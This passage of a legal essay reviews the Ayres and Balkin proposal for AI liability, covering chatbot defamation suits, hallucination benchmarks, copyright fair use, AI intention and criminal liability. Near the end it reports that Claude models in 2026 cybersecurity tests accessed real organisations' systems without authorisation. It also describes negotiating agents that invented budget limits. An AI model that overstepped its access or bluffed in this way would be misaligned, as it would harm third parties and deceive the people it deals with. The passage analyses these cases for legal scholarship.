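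Starbuck's earlier suit over a Meta chatbot settled after four months, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026). In another suit against Google, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline. Volokh's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) calls the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. Wolf River can probably rely on negligence, in which case a court may have to decide what precautions a careful designer would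 take.

By June 2026 Volokh had counted nine such claims in American courts. Sergii Grybniak brought the two newest, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud, and a court found that he had sold unregistered securities but did not find fraud. He says that output from Google and X reported a fraud ruling against him and continued to do so after he complained.

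In 2024 Ayres and Balkin could say that language models, unlike reporters, do not investigate sources. Products such as AI Overviews now cite sources, and Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. People often bring this kind of claim against newspapers. It is fair to ask if a summary matches its source, whether a reporter or a program wrote it. A designer can also build in a check for this, so the comparison to products still holds, but the standard for reporters is more useful than the essay suggests.

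In June 2026, a Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews as the company's own words after they falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google said it would appeal. Under the court's approach, claimants may not need to trace a falsehood to a design flaw, which makes it stricter on companies than anything Ayres and Balkin propose. No American ruling has yet held an AI company liable for a false output.

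### Are false answers rare enough to rely on?

Ayres and Balkin expected that some models might eventually produce falsehoods so rarely that users could reasonably rely on them. By late 2026, some models were closer to that point than others.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one, not the share of all its answers that are false.

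In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is much lower. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. Together, the two measures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and Opus 5.5 about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly.

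These figures do not measure how often a model would invent a burglary conviction, because the test does not cover private people's criminal records. They do suggest that reasonable reliance depends on which model someone uses, and few landlords will have looked up the numbers. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a list of Volokh's posts, includes a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users come to trust them.

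The figures may be more useful to claimants than to users. Walters could not show what OpenAI should have done differently. Under a risk-utility test, a claimant today could ask why one company's model guesses so much more often than another's, and the developer would have to explain what it would lose by making its model decline more questions.

### Fair use in return for precautions

Someone can infringe copyright without meaning to. A company that prints a photographer's picture in a brochure is liable to her even if it thought it had permission. Intent matters mainly to damages and to liability for other people's copying. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, up from the usual maximum of $30,000, and someone who deliberately encourages others to infringe can also be liable. Since a language model cannot do anything wilfully, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether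 the people who design and use it acted reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin first consider licensing. AI companies could negotiate with copyright owners, or pay a collective body like those that license music to radio stations. But those bodies work because a few companies own much of the music, whereas training data includes work by countless small producers, authors abroad and people nobody can trace. Large owners may refuse to license their work to systems that can produce an endless supply of competing works, and AI companies that already hold rights to their users' data may not want to share it with rivals.

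Fair use is the American defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts normally decide it by comparing one new work with one original. Ayres and Balkin think this makes little sense for a program that can generate any number of works from millions of others. They would make the defence depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce infringement, even if some still happened.

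Those steps might include an output filter that blocks long copied passages or close imitations. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot, for example, has an option to block suggestions that match public code. A prompt filter would catch users who paste in protected works. Companies would also have to update their filters and remove material when copyright owners asked, much as websites do under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The prompt filter could easily block lawful uses. A student who pastes in a chapter and asks for a summary may be making fair use of it, but a filter that recognises only the text would still block her request.

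Ayres and Balkin compare this safe harbour to the securities bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which has a similar exception for reasonable steps. The bill would have made it easier to sue, with the exception limiting that change. But copyright owners can already sue without proving intent, so a safe harbour would only narrow their existing rights.

The proposal's effect on fair use depends on whether reasonable steps are merely required or are enough on their own. Ayres and Balkin call them "a condition of a fair use defense", which suggests that a company must take them and could still lose on other grounds. Soon afterwards they write that if a company has made sufficient efforts, "its practices constitute fair use". If the steps are merely required, the proposal could make the law stricter for a company whose copying would be fair use today without any filters.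 If they are enough, good filters protect a company even if its products ruin the market for the books it copied.

### What has mattered in the copyright cases

In the first major ruling, in February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters material to build a legal search tool (Bloomberg Government, *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom*, 2025). The deciding factor was that the tool competed directly with Thomson Reuters' own service, Westlaw. Wolf Greenfield's *Fair Use in AI Copyright Litigation* points out that Bibas was careful to call the tool "non-generative", which left room for a different result on chatbots.

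In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users to prevent this. He wrote that it would have been a different case if users had received such copies. The ruling gives Ayres and Balkin some support, though Alsup mentioned the filter as background and did not make it a condition of fair use.

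But Alsup also held that Anthropic had no fair use defence for keeping a library of pirated books. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Any workable safe harbour would need a rule about how companies get their training data. The proposed one has none, so a company with excellent filters could apparently claim it even after downloading millions of pirated books.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had trained its model not to reproduce protected text, and even prompts written to extract passages produced no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. Chhabria gave little weight to whether Meta had acted in bad faith by using pirate libraries. Meta won mainly because the authors presented almost no evidence of market harm. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances,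 because a model can flood the market with competing works even if none of them copies anything.

If a model writes thousands of passable romance novels in a week, human novelists lose sales even if none of those novels resembles a particular book. Filters don't prevent this harm. Ayres and Balkin recognise the danger to human authors' incentives but leave other ways of supporting those authors to a future essay. On Chhabria's view, the harm is central to fair use and can't be left for later.

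The US Copyright Office came closer to the essay's approach in its May 2025 report on AI training. It said that effective limits on a model's ability to output protected material could count in a developer's favour, and that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer without settling the matter. Treating precautions as one factor among several fits the weaker reading of the safe harbour, on which good filters help a developer but do not guarantee that it wins. The question is still being litigated. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in New York for summary judgment on fair use against news publishers (OpenAI, *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026).

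In *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), Peter Henderson, Mark Lemley and colleagues had already proposed that the law consider similar safe harbours for developers who use strong technical tools against infringement. Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2024) that the training itself exploits authors' expression and is not fair use. If she is right, infringement occurs during training, before an output filter could prevent it. Neither work is a reply to the essay.

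The Supreme Court has meanwhile made intent more important in one part of copyright law. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued an internet provider for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The Court ruled for the provider in March 2026, holding that knowing about customers' infringement does not by itself make a company liable. The company must have intended its service to be used for infringement, meaning that it encouraged the infringement or tailored the service to it.

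When a chatbot gives a user the song lyrics they asked for, the AI company's liability now depends largely on who did the copying. If the company did, it is liable without any proof of intent and has good reason to want a safe harbour. If the user did, *Cox* may already protect the company, even if it never installed a filter.

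## Do AI systems lack intentions, and is it enough to hold people liable?

Ayres and Balkin deny only that AI agents, "at least the ones we currently have", have intentions "in the way that humans do". A program might still have something close enough to an intention for a court to use. Whether it does is a separate question from who should be liable. An AI agent without intentions might be hard to control through its owners, and suing people might still be the best legal approach even if an agent has intentions.

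### Intention as a disposition

The fullest reply on intentions is *Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan (who also defends negligence law) and colleagues. They want companies to design AI agents that refuse to break the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Under their plan, AI agents would have legal duties but not legal personhood. They expect critics to object that AI has no mental states, since many duties concern acts done with a particular state of mind, and they attribute this objection to Ayres and Balkin.

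One of their answers is that an intention may largely be a plan or disposition to do what advances a goal and avoid what hinders it. That definition does not require feelings or consciousness, and developers already try to train such dispositions into their models.

They also think courts can set aside the philosophical questions and ask which way of attributing mental states best protects people. Courts already infer human intent from evidence because they can't observe minds directly. For an AI agent, the evidence could include its instructions, the information it had and the reasoning it wrote out before acting. Interpretability research, which tries to determine what a model's internal calculations represent, might one day show whether the model foresaw a result.

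Suppose the used-car chatbot tells a buyer that a car has never been in an accident. If its recorded reasoning shows that it had read about the crash and hid it to close the sale, most people would call that a lie. If it misread the repair record, it made a mistake. Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intention treats the two cases alike, because both falsehoods were foreseeable. A court could use the evidence O'Keefe and colleagues describe to tell them apart and find fraud only in the first. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so O'Keefe and colleagues warn against treating innocent-looking reasoning as proof of innocence.

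Their last answer is that many rules can be applied without finding a mental state. Their example is the offence of making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. An AI agent that never makes such statements complies with the rule, whether or not it has a mental state. If it does make one, a court could ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. Ayres and Balkin also favour an objective standard, but this one is applied to the AI agent's conduct instead of its makers' care.

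The two sides agree on much else. O'Keefe and colleagues quote with approval the rule against a reduced duty of care, and they insist that duties for AI agents would not excuse developers or users. They differ on whether the AI agent can owe a duty. Balkin had said in his lecture on robotics that people who criticise an algorithm are "criticizing the Rabbi, not the Golem", referring to the rabbi of Jewish legend who made a servant out of clay. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could see a murder coming and retract its blade, they would require it to do so. Someone would have to build that knife, so in practice much of the duty would fall on its maker, as Ayres and Balkin want.

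### Fifty broken servers and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay think legal intent is a tool for deciding who should bear responsibility, and has never been a description of anyone's inner life. They criticise two responses to AI. One treats AI systems as emerging persons. The other, which they call "metaphysical denial", holds that systems without consciousness cannot have intentions, so a human must always be responsible. They cite Ayres and Balkin's essay as an example of denial, but two footnotes later they cite it to show that the law can ascribe intentions to entities that have none.

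The second citation is the fairer one. Ayres and Balkin deny that programs have humanlike intentions and then explain how the law can manage anyway. Gervais and Nay also place liability on people and companies, reject legal personhood for AI and take no position on machine consciousness. The real disagreement is about when to treat a program's conduct as intentional. Ayres and Balkin would do it "where necessary". Gervais and Nay would weigh five factors:

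- how independently the system acts
- how persistently it pursues a goal
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

The same conduct could count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. This approach is more careful than a general presumption, but only the first two factors have much to do with purpose. A chatbot doesn't act more purposefully because its users are children. Their age is a good reason to demand more care from the company, and a court could say so without mentioning intent.

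Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave in ways that courts would take as signs of intent in a person. In the first, an AI agent had to build a web server that checked users' identities while the test environment kept breaking, with missing software, failed permissions and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal and hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when the failures were at their worst, apparently because small repairs wouldn't work and it had to start again with a new design.

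In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to keep costs down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. They reached agreement every time. Nobody had told them to bluff, but they invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions.

The first experiment shows that the agent kept to its instructions. The goal came from the researchers, so the agent's persistence is better evidence of what they wanted than of any purpose of its own. A satnav also reroutes when a road closes, and no court would ask what it intended. Fifty trials without a change of goal are statistically compatible with the agent changing its goal up to about 6% of the time. Since the task was harmless, the experiment could not show whether the agent would have broken the law to finish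 it.

The negotiations come closer to wrongdoing, but people bluff about their budgets too, and models learn from what people write. Fraud requires a speaker who knows the statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. An agent with no real budget may have been playing a buyer rather than hiding a fact. Gervais and Nay accept that neither experiment establishes consciousness or moral agency. They also report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and initially evaluated the results with minimal human steering, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat them.

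The results may be more useful as evidence about people. A company that knows its AI agent invents budget limits can foresee that the agent will mislead a customer. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, deny that AI can have mens rea but propose using its behaviour in this way. They treat a system's pursuit of goals as evidence of human intent, its predictions as evidence of what people could foresee, and its safety features as evidence of how much care people took.

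### Should AI agents have something to lose?

Even with good evidence, a court may find that everyone behind an AI agent was careful. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) list Ayres and Balkin among the scholars who would divide liability among humans, and argue that this will not be enough. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Wal-Mart should pay if a manager encouraged the killing or if proper screening would have prevented it. But usually the employee has hidden the plan and is best placed to stop it, so it would be perverse if the law could act only against Wal-Mart. AI agents also make countless decisions that nobody reviews, and checking them all could cost more than the agents are worth.

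This argument requires only that AI agents pursue goals and change their behavior when it becomes expensive, not that they be conscious. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every act on its behalf would need a secure digital certificate, which would make the act traceable to a human owner. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI agents. Because AI agents need computing power to do anything, an A-corp that paid damages would have less to spend on its managers' goals.

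But the law would have to punish the right agent. Arbel and colleagues describe identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. Thousands of copies of a model may share one goal or work against each other, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve this problem themselves, because AI managers would not give valuable permissions to agents with different goals, and badly run A-corps would go out of business.

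This is a prediction about companies that do not yet exist. Arbel and colleagues point out that today's AI agents already work around costs and technical limits, and have built an online simulation in which models respond to changing legal incentives. This is some evidence for the prediction, but a model that responds to incentives in a simulation may not guard a company's assets for years. It might also guard them too well. Kolt warned that AI agents with their own resources could develop interests that conflict with their owners'.

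Strict liability for owners would address part of the Wal-Mart argument more simply. An owner who must pay even after taking care has a reason to use fewer AI agents, or safer ones. Ayres and Balkin would apply strict liability only where humans already face it, so under their proposal owners who take care would often lack this reason.

### When nobody can be found

Balkin held in 2015 that the law should divide rights and duties among human beings, a position that Arbel and colleagues quote and want to go beyond. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, is closer to Balkin. In a remark quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), she says that AI can act intelligently but "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates".

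Rajagopalan's 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, supports this with history. Corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers have all had legal personality, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without such a person. Making it a legal person would give a lawsuit a named defendant, but would not provide a representative, any money or a way to stop the agent.

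The paper also exposes a weakness in Ayres and Balkin's proposal. Rajagopalan tests negligence, strict liability, agency law and two other doctrines against AI agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. All five fail because there is nobody to hold responsible. It doesn't help a victim that humans are the "real parties in interest" if she cannot find them. According to the Marginal Revolution post, the person who set up an AI agent might, for example, die, live in a country such as North Korea, or hide behind a shell company with no money.

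Rajagopalan proposes rules for AI agents modeled on those for aircraft, ships and trucks. Agents would need registration, identification and verification, somebody able to pay for harm, and records covering the whole time they operate. The authorities could suspend agents. The essay introduced by the Marginal Revolution post considers requiring untethered agents to hold capital.

An A-corp would also have a known human owner and assets, so these proposals have more in common than the argument about personhood suggests. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart, for example to create an "individual" that the law can sanction. But if the aim is only to compensate victims, compulsory insurance could do that without putting AI agents in charge of property, so the case for A-corps depends on whether the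 threat of losing assets would change what AI agents do.

Legislators in a few US states have introduced bills that would deny AI legal personhood, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed in 2026 to let AI agents own and manage corporations.

### Punishing people for what AI does

Ayres and Balkin's rule is hardest to accept in criminal law, because most serious offences require more than negligence. American criminal law does sometimes punish negligence, but the Model Penal Code, a template many states have drawn on, ranks it as the lowest of four levels of fault, below recklessness, knowledge and purpose.

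The English case *R v Jaswant Singh Chail* (2023), described in Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), shows the difficulty. A mentally ill man told his companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who had said what the chatbot said would probably have been guilty as an accessory, which requires an intention to assist or encourage the crime. Read literally, Ayres and Balkin's rule would let a court convict a careless product manager as an accessory. The manager's company might well deserve a negligence suit, but the manager did not intend to assist or encourage the crime.

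Gervais and Nay would look for recklessness, the conscious disregard of a risk, in the decision to deploy. A prosecutor would examine what the developer or deployer knew when it released the system, and would not have to show that anyone foresaw the exact harm. Experiments like the negotiations make it harder for companies to plead ignorance. Courts might treat a company that deliberately avoided testing as if it had known what the tests would show. Legislatures could also make it an endangerment offence to deploy AI without adequate controls, even if nobody gets hurt. Gervais and Nay would leave most cases to civil courts and regulators, with criminal law as a backstop.

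This keeps the guilty mind, and I would expect many criminal lawyers to prefer it to a negligence rule.

Recklessness is not enough for an offence that requires purpose or knowledge, so a developer whose AI agent commits such an offence would escape liability unless the legislature created a new offence. Krook would go further and create strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. He would also apply strict liability to users, and to people whom AI agents hire online, where the risks are common knowledge. These offences would be harsher than Ayres and Balkin's rule because a court could convict even someone who had taken care.

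Criminal law can also hold the wrong person responsible. Mukherjee and Chang recall that prosecutors declined to charge Uber after one of its self-driving test cars was involved in a fatal 2018 crash. The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Mukherjee and Chang worry that the nearest human will be blamed, however little control that person had. An endangerment offence for AI would need to cover the people who decide to deploy a system, not just whoever is watching it.

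### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had given them access. As is standard for such tests, they were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released models have. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, which its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

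Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would make the models' beliefs irrelevant. A court would ask whether the third party should have caught the misconfiguration, and whether Anthropic should have checked the connection itself or watched the models more closely. Anthropic could point out that testing without safeguards is standard practice, but a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it. The affected organisations would at least know whom to sue, so this is a fairly easy case for holding people liable, provided negligence law covers the kind of loss they suffered.

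The presumption of intention works less well. A model instructed to break into systems will foreseeably break into any it can reach, so the law would presume that Claude meant to enter a real company's systems. But Claude had been told that no real company was there. A human tester who honestly believed that would have much the same defence as the traveller who took the wrong suitcase. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a court consider both the instructions and the signs that they were wrong. If a reasonable person with the same information would have realised that the systems were real, the model's conduct would fall short of the standard, and Anthropic's assessment suggests that it did.

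A model can act recklessly even if its developers did not. Anthropic attributes the connection to a mistake, which suggests negligence at most, unless somebody knew of the danger and went ahead. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate with access to transcripts and employees, so more evidence may emerge. The main US computer-crime statute punishes intentional access, but Ayres and Balkin's rule, read literally, could make an engineer who carelessly misconfigured the test guilty of hacking.

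The answer might differ for a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A court considering recklessness would ask whether the testers knew of the risk and whether the value of the test justified taking it.

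An A-corp would probably not have prevented the first group of incidents. The threat of damages deters an AI agent only if it expects its actions to have real consequences, and these models had been told they were in a simulation. The people running the tests could have checked the connection, and liability would give them a reason to do so.
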